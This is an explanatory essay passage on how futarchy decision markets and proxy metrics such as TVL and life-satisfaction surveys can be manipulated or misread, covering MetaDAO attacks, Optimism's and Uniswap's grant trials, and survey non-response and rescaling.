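Depth is the amount of money available to take the other side of a trade. Many of these markets use an automated pool that holds dollars and tokens and keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If the pool holds $100,000 in dollars, a purchase of about $2,500 raises the token's price from $0.98 to $1.03. In a pool ten times as deep, the same increase takes $25,000. MetaDAO requires proposers to secure a minimum amount of liquidity for their markets. The rule is meant to deter spam, but a deeper pool also makes the price more expensive to move.

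After the initial purchase, the attacker also has to buy from everyone who sells at the raised price. Delphi Digital explains that only trades in the winning market produce gains or losses, so the cost depends on which market the attacker trades in. An attacker who buys overpriced pass tokens loses money only if the proposal passes, while one who sells fail tokens cheaply to push down their price loses money only if it fails. A proposer who trades only in the pass market therefore pays for the manipulation only if it succeeds, and can use the proceeds to do so.

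### Hanson's case that manipulators add only noise

Hanson argues that a trade moves a price because other traders suspect the buyer knows something. If they can see that the buyer has some other motive, and they have enough money, they sell until the price returns to where it was. If they can't tell which trades are manipulative but know roughly how much manipulation to expect and in which direction, they discount for it.

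Suppose traders expect an interested party to push a price up by four cents, so they mark it down by four to compensate. The price ends up two cents too high if the party pushes it up by six, and two cents too low if the party pushes it up by only two. As long as traders guess correctly on average, the manipulator adds noise but no bias. Manipulators also lose money on average, and the chance to win that money attracts people who study the question more carefully. Hanson concludes that a market with more manipulators should be no less accurate than one with fewer, and may be more accurate.

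He makes a similar argument about thin markets, in which few people trade. If a thin market decided something important, interested parties could move its price with very little money. Their rivals would then join in, or speculators would trade against them, and the market would no longer be thin.

The argument depends on other traders having plenty of money. Hanson's example of a rich manipulator is Bill Gates, whose fortune is small compared with the money available to all speculators. That comparison works for a national market that speculators worldwide are watching, but less well for a DAO with a $2 million treasury.

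Traders also have to be right on average about which way the manipulator is pushing the price, and how hard. They will often know the direction, since someone who proposes to pay himself a million dollars wants the proposal to pass. They will find it harder to tell whether he also knows something good about the proposal, and the first use of a new tactic may surprise everyone.

Even if both conditions hold, noise that averages to zero can do lasting damage. If a DAO wrongly approves the transfer of its entire treasury, wrongly rejecting a good proposal later won't recover the funds, so the DAO can't rely on errors canceling out the way a forecaster can over a hundred questions.

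*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes Othman and Sandholm's result that in some decision markets, a fully informed trader can gain by causing the worse option to win, even with no stake in the decision.

Suppose policy A would produce an outcome of 0.75 and trades at 0.70, while policy B would produce 0.65 and trades at 0.40. A trader who knows this could trade honestly by buying A, for a profit of at most 0.05 a share. But the trader could instead sell A down to 0.60 and buy B up to 0.64. B then wins because its price is higher, the losing trades in A are void, and the early purchases of B earn almost 0.25 a share. Competition would limit this, since anyone else who knew A's true value could buy it at 0.60, but a single well-informed trader in a quiet market would face no such competition.

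### The experimental evidence

Hanson says that laboratory experiments he ran with colleagues, from 2006 and 2007, confirm that manipulators don't make prices less accurate. He also cites a field test in which Colin Camerer bet on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled the bets about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds was gone within about 20 minutes.

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) gives reasons for caution about both the laboratory and the racetrack studies. The laboratory traders were typically students betting on outcomes such as the number of balls in an urn, and each study could run only a handful of markets. Racegoers had seen many similar races, so they probably agreed on what the odds should be. Records of real attempts, such as one during the 1999 Berlin state election, show that people try to manipulate these markets, but nobody knows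 what the prices would have been without those attempts.

Rasooly and Rozzi dealt with this by randomly dividing 817 markets into three groups between December 2023 and April 2024. The markets were on Manifold, a site where people bet with a currency they could at the time convert into charitable donations. Rasooly and Rozzi bet "yes" in a third of the markets until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bet "no" in another third until it fell by 5, and left the rest alone. This opened a 10-point gap between the "yes" and "no" groups, which would have closed if traders had corrected the price changes.

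It was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders and activity. They also recovered faster where the forecasting site Metaculus had posted the same question, which gave traders an independent estimate. A follow-up with a currency redeemable for dollars had broadly similar results.

These markets were small, with an average of 27 traders, and the experimenters left out any that would have cost more than about $2 to move. Nothing depended on the prices, so nobody had much reason to defend them. The pushes were also small enough to look plausible, and larger ones might have faded faster. Hanson's theory survives in one sense, because pushes in random directions cancelled out across the 817 markets. But someone who wanted to raise a particular price by 5 points could have kept most of the increase for weeks, so a three-day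 vote would have ended long before traders corrected the price.

### Attempts on MetaDAO

Early attempts to influence MetaDAO's decisions were fairly open. According to Helius, Ben Hawkins missed the first fundraising round and then asked MetaDAO, in Proposal 6, to sell him 1,500 new META at $33.33 each when the market price was $55 to $60. The discount was worth between $32,500 and $40,000. He committed more than $250,000 to driving up the pass market, but the proposal failed. His second attempt, Proposal 8, was for 500 META and also failed. Helius takes this as evidence that wealth does not sway the system, and it is some evidence, though everyone could see what Hawkins wanted and why.

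A far more hostile attempt began on 31 July 2026, according to Blockworks' *The Market Said No*. Someone proposed that Umbra, a privacy project governed through MetaDAO's markets, transfer 1.57 million USDC, nearly its whole treasury, to the proposer's own wallet. The attacker raised the pass price with small purchases, then sold $103,600 worth of tokens in the fail market, driving its price down to $0.26. Another trader then sold $86,000 worth in the pass market, and over the next eight minutes, 67 trades pushed the pass price back below the fail price. The attacker stopped soon afterwards, and the proposal failed with the pass price 17% below the fail price.

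The attacker had put in about $135,000 of the $358,000 traded but lost only part of it, because the purchases in the pass market were void once the proposal failed. The loss was the discount on the tokens the attacker sold in the fail market, and it went to the people who bought them. The $86,000 sale was also void, so that seller earned nothing from it directly. The trade was still safe, because if the proposal had passed, the seller would have got out of an emptied project at an inflated price.

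Blockworks contrasts this with an attack the month before on BonkDAO, which used ordinary token voting. The attacker bought about $4.4 million of tokens, enough to meet a 1% quorum, and approved a proposal that took an estimated $20 million. Few holders had voted. Decision markets did better because they paid people to notice such attacks.

Umbra was an easy case in one respect, because giving away the treasury was obviously a bad idea. A manipulated approval of an overpriced contract would be much harder to spot, because it looks like any other approval from the outside. The record of failed attacks is therefore weak evidence of how many subtle ones have worked.

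### When trading against a proposal doesn't pay

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a forum essay, describes several of these subtler cases. In one, a proposer asks a DAO for $1 million for consulting it doesn't need. The token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1.00 if it failed. The proposal passes only if the pass price is 2% above the fail price, so the proposer has to hold the pass price at $1.02 and loses four cents on every token other traders sell at that price. Those traders would have to sell 25 million tokens to wipe out the proposer's $1 million gain. If they sell only 10 million, the proposer loses $400,000 on the trades and receives $1 million.

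Holders might well sell too few pass tokens, because selling them means agreeing to leave the project if the proposal passes. A holder who expects the token to do well over the next few years may prefer to accept a 2% loss. Letting outsiders bet on a fall would bring in more sellers, but those outsiders need to be fairly sure of their facts.

A vague proposal can deter sceptics from betting against it. Suppose a proposer asks for $750,000 for a deal with confidential partners, and a sceptic thinks the deal is 60% likely to be bad. Selling a million pass tokens earns the sceptic $26,000 if the deal is bad, but loses $60,000 if the secret details are good. That is an average loss of $8,400, so the sceptic doesn't bet, despite thinking the deal is probably bad.

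A proposer can also profit from uncertainty without buying anything. In another example from the essay, a $600,000 marketing campaign is worth $1.2 million with a promotion by a major exchange and $100,000 without one. The chance of the promotion is 20%, so the campaign loses $280,000 on average. But traders expect the proposal to pass mainly if news of the promotion arrives during the vote, so they price the pass tokens for that case. The price can therefore clear the threshold before anyone knows whether the promotion will happen. According to the essay, the effect partly limits itself, because a high price also lets the proposal pass in some cases where the promotion falls through.

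Threats work more directly. A company that supplies liquidity can demand $500,000 for a service worth $100,000 and threaten to withdraw if refused. If the threat is credible, the fail price drops below the pass price. The prices are accurate, since paying is now better than refusing, but a DAO with a rule against paying would receive fewer threats.

One reply to the essay doubts that holders are so passive. The reply's writer, who holds the token of the arbitration project Kleros, would value the token 5% to 10% lower if a proposal that extracted 1% or 2% passed, because approval would show that the project was open to more extraction. The essayist answers that one approval doesn't make another easier, because the next proposal would face the same threshold. But holders could reasonably learn from an approval that the threshold is easier to beat than they had thought. The Kleros holder's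 reaction would protect a DAO well if it were common, but nobody has shown that it is.

### What a token price leaves out

Even when nobody manipulates it, a token price measures only what the token is worth to people who might own it. If a DAO runs a wallet app and doubles the app's fees, token holders may gain $1 million while users lose $3 million. The price reflects the users' loss only to the extent that they leave or use the app less, so it hardly reflects losses to people who can't easily switch. A security fix that protects users but brings in no income could lower the price by the cost of the work.

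How much a token's price misleads depends on the project's goal. The investment fund mtnCapital raised about $5.7 million through MetaDAO in 2025 and did badly. Blockworks' *Umbra’s ICO and MetaDAO’s ‘Unruggable’ futarchy take center stage* reports that the fund's members used a decision market to wind it up and return the money that September. The fund existed to make its token holders richer, so the token price was close to the goal. For a privacy project such as Umbra, the price is a good guard against theft but doesn't reliably show whether people's transactions stay private.

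The price also reflects events that have nothing to do with the project. *DAOs, Tokens, and Goodhart's Forest* (spengrah, 2020) gives the example of UMA, whose token rose from around $6 to as much as $27 after another protocol, SushiSwap, began rewarding people for depositing it. A DAO that paid its staff by token price would have rewarded them for SushiSwap's decision. Comparing pass and fail prices avoids much of this problem because an outside event usually moves both, but neither price reflects users' losses.

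### Deposits that grow without depositors

TVL is closer to a measure of use, since it counts the money people have put into an application. But it values those deposits in dollars, so it also changes with the prices of the deposited assets. An app that holds 1,000 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, has a TVL of $2 million when ETH costs $2,000. If the price rises to $3,000, the TVL rises to $3 million without any new deposits.

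This drift can also hide a decline. If depositors withdraw 300 of the 1,000 ETH while the price rises, the remaining 700 are worth $2.1 million, so TVL rises 5% even though 30% of the deposits have gone. A funder can separate the two effects by valuing the change in deposits at the old price. The withdrawals then count as a loss of $600,000, and the price rise on the remaining ETH counts as a gain of $700,000.

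The same money can also count several times. Suppose a user deposits $100 of staked ETH, a token that represents ETH earning a return elsewhere, in a lending app as collateral. The user borrows $80 of ETH, converts it into more staked ETH, deposits that, borrows $64, and so on, eventually reaching $500 of collateral and $400 of debt. If TVL is defined as collateral plus the money lenders have supplied, the app reports $900, though the user and the lenders put in only $500 between them. The staking app counts the $500 of staked ETH again. This isn't dishonest, and people do it to increase their returns, but a funder who rewards TVL also rewards this repeated borrowing.

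Projects can rent deposits as well. A grant of $100,000, passed on to depositors as a bonus of 5% a year, pays for about $24 million of deposits for 30 days. The deposits are real, but many of the depositors came for the bonus and have little reason to stay when it ends. Whether this is gaming depends on the goal. A lending market may need a large pool before borrowers will come, in which case paying for a month of deposits is a sensible investment. A funder that measures TVL on the last day of the bonus can't tell such a market from one that will be empty a week later.

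Several programmes often pay for the same deposits. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, a review of grants made in the first half of 2025, gives the example of Sake Finance, which gained $9 million in deposits while three incentive programmes were supporting it. The analysts credited each grant with between 1% and 50% of a project's growth, depending on what else was paying for it. These percentages are informed guesses, and grant reviewers disputed them on the forum.

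They also disputed the basic data. The project Spark had about $400 million available in its contracts, but the analysts counted only $20 million because their data source, DefiLlama, includes active deposits and leaves out idle assets. Another project, Bedrock, received its first tokens on 29 May, but the analysts measured its growth from 20 March. They also divided that growth by the whole grant, though Bedrock had received only 40% of it. Dividing by the tokens received, with no other correction, raised the return from $5.43 of TVL per token to $13.59.

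For the following season, Open Source Observer (OSO) started measuring from the date of the grant or the first payment, whichever came first. The projects chosen for grants had gained about $455 million in TVL since September 2025, and OSO attributed $3.0 million of that to the grants. Much of the difference comes from one project, Tydro, which had gathered about $494 million before it received any of its grant. Twelve projects had received money by then. OSO reported changes in deposits for nine of them, four of which had lost deposits since. The $3.0 million still includes some price movement, which OSO did not separate out.

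### Optimism's trial of futarchy

Optimism let a decision market choose grants by expected total value locked (TVL) in a trial it announced in early 2025. Forecasters would estimate how much each project's TVL would grow across the Superchain, the family of blockchains built on Optimism's software, if the project received 100,000 OP. The five projects with the highest forecasts would get the money. To compare the two methods, Optimism's Grants Council, a committee that normally reviews applications, would also choose five projects from the same list.

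The company Butter ran the markets. Forecasters bought UP tokens if they thought the current estimate for a project was too low, and DOWN tokens if they thought it was too high. They traded with play money, and those who had already taken part in Optimism's governance received more of it. The most accurate forecasters could win real OP. To sign up, forecasters needed Farcaster and Telegram accounts, partly to keep out Sybil accounts.

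Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 4,122 sign-ups, about nine in ten, were suspected bots. The remaining 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades, and almost 89% of these forecasters were new to Optimism's governance. The forecasts covered 22 projects over the 84 days from 20 March to 12 June.

The two methods agreed on two projects, Rocket Pool and SuperForm, and differed on three each:

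| Project | Forecast TVL increase | Market's rank | Council's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59m | 1 | 2 |
| SuperForm | $48m | 2 | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | $47m | 3 | 6 |
| Avantis | $44m | 4 | below 10 |
| Polynomial | $41.2m | 5 | below 10 |
| Extra Finance | $39.7m | 7 | 1 |
| Reservoir Protocol | $38.8m | 8 | 5 |
| Gyroscope | $37.4m | 10 | 4 |

The five projects the market chose gained about $32.5 million more than the council's five. Optimism attributes the difference mainly to Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of a place. If one council member had scored it slightly higher, most of the market's advantage would have disappeared. The market's choices also had more extreme results, including the two best and the worst of all the projects selected.

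The market greatly overestimated how much its five projects would gain. It forecast about $239 million in total, while one forum participant put the actual gain at about $31 million. Optimism puts the overestimate at about $200 million and suggests several reasons for it: nobody lost real money by being too optimistic, participants could raise a forecast to win a project a grant, and the markets opened with 50 million play tokens, which may have anchored the forecasts. Anchoring would fit the narrow range of the top ten forecasts, which all fell between $37 million and $59 million.

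Rocket Pool had the highest forecast of all, but its Superchain TVL stayed at zero. It issues a staked ETH token and was working to get people to deposit that token in other applications on the Superchain. Forecasters seem to have confused those deposits, which would count towards the other applications' TVL, with deposits in Rocket Pool itself, which the trial measured. The council made the same mistake and ranked Rocket Pool second, so the fault lay in how the question defined success. Better forecasters might only have seen sooner that the answer was zero.

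A participant who wrote as a member of the council objected to using it as a control group. The participant said that the council, which usually studies detailed plans, had this time received "names on a spreadsheet without much else". The participant had left some places on the ballot blank and thought a random choice from the list would have been a better comparison. Optimism replied that the council had been free, and even advised, to collect its usual applications. Both accounts can be true, and either way the trial compared the market with a committee that was not doing its normal work.

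The same participant asked to see the results in ETH and euros, because some of the growth might come from asset prices. The dollar had fallen by about 10% against the euro since the trial opened. Price changes would affect all the projects to some extent, but the deposits in an app that mostly holds ETH would rise and fall in value with ETH, while those in an app that mostly holds dollar tokens would not. The ranking could therefore depend on which tokens people had deposited.

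A later analysis, posted under Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, tested whether the grants had caused any growth. It compared projects just above the cut-off with those just below, on the assumption that they were otherwise alike. The fifth and sixth projects were almost tied, with prices of 0.41237 and 0.41201, and only the fifth received a grant. The grants initially appeared to raise TVL, but after the analysis adjusted for each project's earlier growth, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant. The 8,514 daily observations came from only 22 projects, five of them with grants, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest real effect.

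This suggests that the market was picking projects that were already growing. Traders had good reason to favor them, because they were forecasting how much each project would gain if it received a grant. By that measure, a project that would gain $50 million with or without the grant ranks above one that would gain $20 million with it and nothing without it. A funder that wants its money to make a difference should choose the second project.

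### The follow-up with Uniswap

The Uniswap Foundation, which supports the exchange Uniswap, worked with Butter to run the next version with real money. The foundation's *Lending Protocol Growth Grant distributed via CFMs* set aside $900,000 for grants to lending applications on its blockchain, Unichain, and $100,000 to encourage people to trade. For a first grant of $100,000, forecasters bet from 7 to 11 July 2025 on the TVL of four applications: Compound, Euler, Morpho and Venus.

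The foundation's two accounts of the rule for choosing a winner differ. At the launch, *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols* (Geer, 2025) said the application with the highest forecast would win. In September, *Case Study* (Geer, 2025) said the winner was the application with the greatest difference between its forecasts with and without the grant. The second rule would correct the main flaw in Optimism's question, which the first would repeat.

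Morpho won, and its TVL averaged $207 million over the following 30 days, which Geer describes as 11.8% higher than expected. The expected figure appears to be the $185 million that Liam, who applied on Morpho's behalf, had predicted with the grant. Morpho therefore beat its own applicant's estimate, and an applicant has some reason to choose an estimate that will be within reach after the grant is decided.

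Liam had also predicted $150 million of deposits without the grant. If both estimates were right, $100,000 bought $35 million of deposits for a month, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the money. Morpho already had a $500,000 rewards package for Unichain, 60% of it for people who supplied ETH. Liam's application defined TVL as supplied liquidity plus collateral, which counts circular borrowing more than once, and part of the new grant was to support that borrowing.

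Only 29 people traded, and their total volume was just over $70,000, less than the grant they were deciding. By Hanson's argument, a valuable decision should attract enough traders to make the market deep, but this grant did not. Geer attributes the low turnout partly to the difficulty of forecasting TVL, and also reports that insiders had more influence than the foundation had expected. An insider at one of the four applications would have known more than most about its coming deposits and would also have wanted it to win, so other traders could not easily tell whether the insider's trades reflected information or manipulation.

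## How wellbeing surveys can be distorted

User counts and deposits are only indirect evidence that anyone is better off. A government or funder could instead ask people how their lives are going. The World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes, asks "how satisfied are you with your life as a whole these days?" and takes answers from 1 to 10. The polling company Gallup uses the Cantril ladder, on which respondents say which step they are on, from 0 for the worst possible life for them to 10 for "the best possible life for you". Both questions call for a considered judgement of a whole life, which can differ from a person's mood that day. The average answer serves as a proxy metric for how well the population is doing.

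### Why governments want to ask

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces. White (2015), in *The Problems with Measuring and Using Happiness for Policy Purposes*, opposes happiness targets but accepts much of the case against GDP, which leaves out housework, unpaid childcare and the damage from pollution. Frey and Stutzer (2011) add that national accounts value much of what governments do at what it costs. If a school spends more but teaches no better, its measured output can still rise. In principle, a life-satisfaction question avoids these gaps because respondents can consider anything they like.

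According to *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026), 85% of the OECD countries that have a national wellbeing framework already use life satisfaction as a measure, and British guidance encourages officials to assess policies by their effect on it.

People want things that questions about happiness or life satisfaction don't capture well. *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart’s Law* (2019) cites an experiment in which people were more likely to choose a higher-income option than to think it would make them happier or more satisfied. If those choices reflect what people care about, a government that maximised the survey average would give them less income than they want. This misdirected effort would happen even if everybody answered honestly.

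The average wellbeing score can also change when nobody's life has changed. People can falsify it, a different mix of people can answer the survey, or the same people can start to mean something different by a score of 7.

### Reasons to misreport happiness

Frey and Stutzer argue that a happiness average is informative largely because little depends on it. Once it becomes a target, the government has a reason to make it look good. Officials can decide whether the survey covers prisoners, illegal residents and people with mental illness, how to treat people who don't reply, and how to weight each part of an index. If they can't improve one indicator, they can cheaply commission another. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, add that officials could reorder the questions, since context affects the answers, or discard unwelcome replies as insincere. Nobody could check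 the result against people's true satisfaction, because only the respondents know how satisfied they are.

Citizens also have reasons to misreport. If unhappy regions receive more public money, residents can attract it by claiming to be unhappier than they are. Frey and Gallus expect people to use the survey as a vote, so that left-wing respondents under a right-wing government understate their happiness and right-wing respondents overstate it. Suppose 30% of respondents support the government and add half a point to their true score, while 20% oppose it and subtract half a point. The average is then 0.05 too high. If the other side wins the next election and both groups reverse their behaviour, the average falls by 0.1.

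There is good evidence that governments manipulate important economic statistics, but neither Frey and Stutzer nor Frey and Gallus document a government rigging a happiness index. In the 1980s, Britain's headline unemployment figure counted people who claimed benefits, so the government lowered it whenever it restricted who could claim. Frey and Stutzer quote the finding that all but one of the changes moved the figure downwards. Their other examples concern national income and public debt, and Frey and Gallus also take theirs from economic statistics.

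There is less reason to think that citizens answer strategically. In a survey of 1,000 people, a respondent who answers 0 instead of 7 lowers the average by only 0.007, so lying to win a regional grant is hardly worth the trouble. But people who lie out of political spite may not care how small the effect is, and a local campaign could coordinate many answers. People also seem to exaggerate their wellbeing when nothing is at stake. In one experiment, subjects who had promised to tell the truth reported lower wellbeing than those who had not. However, a constant exaggeration would do little harm to comparisons over time, and the promise made little difference to estimates of which factors are associated with happiness.

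In a futarchy, companies and traders would have a motive too, because they could hold bets on a welfare measure that includes happiness, or want a policy that depends on it. They might run social media campaigns to change what people think doing "well" means, or which number feels normal. If people came to see 5 instead of 7 as the ordinary answer, the average would fall without anyone being worse off. They might also bribe pollsters to alter the data, or change how fast poll response rates fall. All three routes are conjecture, since no country has run a futarchy on a wellbeing survey. Bribery is the easiest to imagine, because the founder of Frank found an outsider to invent millions of customer records.

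### A change in who answers

Response rates can distort an average without a single false answer. Suppose half the population would answer 7 and the other half 5, so the true mean is 6. A survey invites 1,000 people, 500 from each half. If 50% of each half respond, the agency receives 250 sevens and 250 fives, and the measured mean is 6. The next year, the response rate of the less satisfied half falls to 30%. The agency now receives 250 sevens and 150 fives:

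(250 × 7 + 150 × 5) / 400 = 6.25.

The measured mean has risen by a quarter of a point, although nobody is happier. The rise depends only on the ratio between the two halves' response rates, so if both rates had fallen to 10%, the mean would have stayed at 6.

The less satisfied half may have stopped responding for innocent reasons, such as longer working hours or a dislike of unknown callers. But an official could produce the same 6.25 on purpose. Frey and Gallus suggest that a government could follow up with non-respondents only in places where it expects high scores. Suppose both halves start at 30%, and reminders sent only to the more satisfied half raise its rate to 50%. The mean rises from 6 to 6.25, and the overall response rate rises from 30% to 40%. A reviewer who looked only at the overall rate would conclude that the survey had improved.

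Excluding a small group has much less effect. If the whole population would average 6 and 1% of it would average 3, leaving out that 1% raises the mean by only 0.03. A reviewer should therefore worry more about reminders than about whether the survey covers prisons, unless the excluded groups are large.

Statisticians can correct for non-response when they know which groups replied less often. If the less satisfied half all live in the north, the agency can count each northern answer as 1/0.3 people and each southern answer as 1/0.5. The 150 fives then stand for 500 people, as do the 250 sevens, and the mean returns to 6. The correction fails if unhappiness stops people from replying. If each region contains equal numbers of sevens and fives, and the fives reply less often in both, weighting by region leaves the mean at 6.25. The agency would need other information about the people who didn't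 reply.

### A change in what a 7 means

Americans' answers to the Cantril ladder suggest that people's use of the scale changes over time. Their average rating was 6.58 in 1959 and 6.81 in 1964, a rise of 0.23 steps. But when interviewers in 1964 asked people where they had stood five years earlier, the average answer was 5.92, which implies a rise of 0.89 steps.

Prati and Senik interpret much of this gap as rescaling: people's idea of the best possible life had improved, so they rated their own lives more strictly. Faulty memory could explain part of the gap. To estimate how much, they interviewed 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart, assuming that the meaning of the scale would hardly change in that time. People remembered their earlier position as 0.12 steps lower than they had reported it. Subtracting 0.12 from the 1959 gap of 0.66 leaves 0.54. If the whole ladder had shifted up by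 0.54 steps, the 6.81 of 1964 would be equivalent to about 7.35 on the 1959 scale.

These corrections add up over the decades. Between 1959 and 2008, the reported average rose by only 0.7, mainly where the series switched from one survey to another, while GDP per person almost tripled. After correcting for rescaling, Prati and Senik find that life satisfaction roughly doubled if the whole ladder shifted without stretching, and reached about two and a half times its 1959 level if the bottom stayed fixed and the top moved away. In the second case, the 2008 average is 17.2 on a scale that originally stopped at 10.

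The opposing explanation is the hedonic treadmill, in which people's aspirations rise with their circumstances and leave them no more satisfied than before. On this view, the flat average is correct, and people misjudge the past because they assess their old income by their present standards. Prati and Senik say that the two explanations can produce identical survey results, that nobody has definitively separated them, and that both may be partly true. Their correction assumes that rescaling is right. It also applies a memory error measured over two weeks to gaps of five years. They support this with a test in which people misremembered their income bracket by about the same average amount after one year and two, and the upward trend remains even if the memory error is five times as large. But memories of life satisfaction may be more biased than memories of income, because people may have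 a stronger wish to see progress in their lives than in their pay.

Rescaling can also hide a decline. Germany's reported life satisfaction rose by about 0.2 points in 2020, although major anxiety and depressive disorders increased by about a quarter worldwide during the pandemic. Ukrainians' reported average was the same in 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion, as in 2018, but Prati and Senik's corrected index shows a significant fall, which is more plausible given the war. In a decision market that settled on the reported average, the war would have counted as harmless, even without manipulation. More honest interviewing wouldn't prevent this kind of drift.

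### The objection to averages

Even if everyone uses the scale in the same way, its steps may not be equal. White objects that going from "mildly happy" to "moderately happy" may not be as large a change as going from "moderately" to "very happy", so averaging the numbers makes the results look more precise than they are. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang strengthened this objection in 2019 by showing that stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others, while keeping the answers in the same order, can reverse almost any ranking of groups by average happiness.

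Suppose everyone in town A answers 6, while in town B 40% of people answer 4 and 60% answer 9. B's average is 7, so B looks happier. But suppose each step between 4 and 6 represents 1.4 units of satisfaction, and each step between 6 and 9 only 0.6. Compared with people in A, the dissatisfied people in B are then 2.8 units worse off and the satisfied ones are 1.8 units better off. The satisfied people raise B's average by 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08 units relative to A's, and the dissatisfied people lower it by 0.4 × 2.8 = 1.12, so A is slightly happier on average.

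This reversal is possible because A has more people at 5 or above, while B has more at 7 or above. If B had at least as many people as A at or above every step, no spacing of the steps could put A ahead. People who give the same answer can also differ in how satisfied they are. Statistical models designed for ordered answers, such as ordered probit, don't avoid the problem, because they assume a shape for the hidden distribution of satisfaction. Fabian et al. (2024) show that in most applications this is closely related to assuming equal steps.

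Some economists have replied that researchers should compare medians. The median person in B answers 9 and the median person in A answers 6, and respacing the scale cannot change that order. But the median is a poor target, because the two-fifths of B who answer 4 could all sink to 0 without changing it. A government judged by the median could therefore neglect them without lowering its score. Another reply is to use response times. People tend to answer faster when their feelings are far from the border between two answers, so the timing gives some information about differences among people who chose the same number.

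Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked people directly how they space the steps. Respondents in Britain and the United States placed the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line, from random starting positions, to show how far apart they had considered them. Kaiser and Lepinteur then scored each person's spacing by

C = SD(gaps) / maximum possible SD(gaps),

where SD is the standard deviation. Equal steps give a C of 0, and a scale on which a single step covers the whole distance gives 1. The average was 0.17 among the 883 people who passed the checks, and most other methods gave somewhat lower figures. People's steps are therefore nearly but not exactly equal.

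Even that small departure can reverse some results. The spacing that reverses towns A and B has a C of only about 0.10. Kaiser and Lepinteur re-ran the analyses in 73 wellbeing papers from leading economics journals and found that a plausible spacing could reverse the direction of about 25% of the results. When they allowed any spacing, the figure rose to about 60%. Results with very strong statistical support usually kept their direction, but barely significant ones often didn't.

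The relative sizes of effects were much less certain than their directions. Estimates of how much extra income would compensate someone for unemployment varied substantially under different plausible assumptions about the spacing between points on the response scale. This is a serious problem for metric-based governance because a government choosing between a tax cut and a jobs programme needs to know how much unemployment reduces satisfaction, not just that it does.

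### Vignettes and calibration questions

Researchers also need to correct for differences in how people use rating scales. One way is to use vignettes, in which an interviewer describes a fictional person and asks respondents to rate that person's life. Suppose Anna and Ben both rate their own lives at 7, but Anna rates the fictional life at 5 and Ben rates it at 8. Anna considers herself better off than the fictional person and Ben considers himself worse off, so their sevens probably mean different things. This method assumes that both imagined the same life, but respondents may fill in missing details from their own circumstances or feel different amounts of sympathy for the fictional person.

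Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, added calibration questions unrelated to people's lives, such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. Everybody sees the same circle, so differences in the ratings should mostly reflect how people use the scale. For each person, the method estimates a shifter (whether they generally give higher or lower numbers) and a stretcher (how much of the scale they use).

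Suppose the average respondent rates three circles at 20, 50 and 80, and Clara rates them at 40, 60 and 80. Clara's answers follow the formula

Clara's number = 26.7 + 0.67 × the average person's number.

If she then rates her life satisfaction at 60, the average person would have rated the same satisfaction at 50, but a rating of 80 needs no correction. So how much scale use matters can depend on where the answers to a question usually fall.

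Benjamin and colleagues found this pattern in a sample of 3,358 online workers. Demographic groups used the scale similarly on questions where the average answer was near 70, but differently where it was near 55. Correcting for scale use therefore barely changed which groups reported more life satisfaction, but it changed several results for anxiety. The correction also had a large effect on estimates of inequality. The variance of wellbeing across people fell by more than half after the researchers removed both random response error and differences in scale use. To test the method, they asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 100, and the correction brought those ratings closer to their height in ordinary units.

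A few calibration questions give only biased and noisy estimates for any one person, so the method corrects averages and other group statistics instead of individual scores. Benjamin and colleagues also estimate that general habits account for only about three-fifths of the differences in scale use. The rest depend on the particular question, and rating circles can't reveal them. In one of the public reviews of the paper in The Unjournal's *Evaluation package*, Caspar Kaiser calls the method a major innovation but asks for more diverse and reliable samples. As of November 2025, a revised version was still to come.

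Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that some people use only a few favourite numbers on the scale, and that less educated people are more likely to do so. This habit, which a shifter and a stretcher would not describe well, makes education and income appear to contribute less to life satisfaction than they do.

### What each remedy protects against

Frey and Stutzer propose a statistics agency modelled on an independent central bank. If it controls the sample, the reminders and the definitions, ministers can't adjust them before an election. A DAO could take the median of several agencies' figures, so that bribing one pollster would achieve little. Neither measure stops respondents from lying or changing their standards. To discourage strategic answers, Frey and Stutzer suggest in-depth interviews and surveys unconnected to any specific policy. A futarchy can't use unconnected surveys, because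 its bets pay out on the answers. Frey and Stutzer acknowledge that these safeguards are untested.

Frey and Gallus recommend watching many indicators, since a government would find it hard to rig them all. But Frey and Stutzer warn that a large supply of indicators lets a government publicise whichever one looks best. Fixing the list before the results come in keeps the protection of many indicators and stops the government from choosing among them afterwards. Asking about many aspects of life also reduces the problem of a single question that undervalues income. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in Constructing a Survey-Based Well-Being Index*, would weight each aspect by what people say they would give up for it. The list must cover everything that matters without counting anything twice, and their list of candidates had grown to more than 2,000. The weights also come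 from survey answers, so people could misreport those too.

Calibration questions protect comparisons between groups whose general habits in using rating scales differ. They don't correct for missing respondents or catch liars, because someone who understates his happiness to embarrass the government has no reason to lie about how dark a circle looks. They would probably also miss most of the rescaling that Prati and Senik describe, since people's idea of the best possible life can rise as their country gets richer without circles looking any darker to them. Benjamin and colleagues suggested in 2017 having the same people rate fixed hypothetical situations year after year. This is better suited to detecting such drift, though it has the weaknesses of vignettes.

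Asking people about their past satisfaction also addresses drift, provided that their memory errors stay constant. But basing payments on the corrected figure would be risky, because the figure rises when people remember the past as worse. A government could therefore raise its score by persuading people that life under its predecessor had been miserable. If a campaign lowered the average remembered score by half a point, the shift version of the index would rise by half a point.

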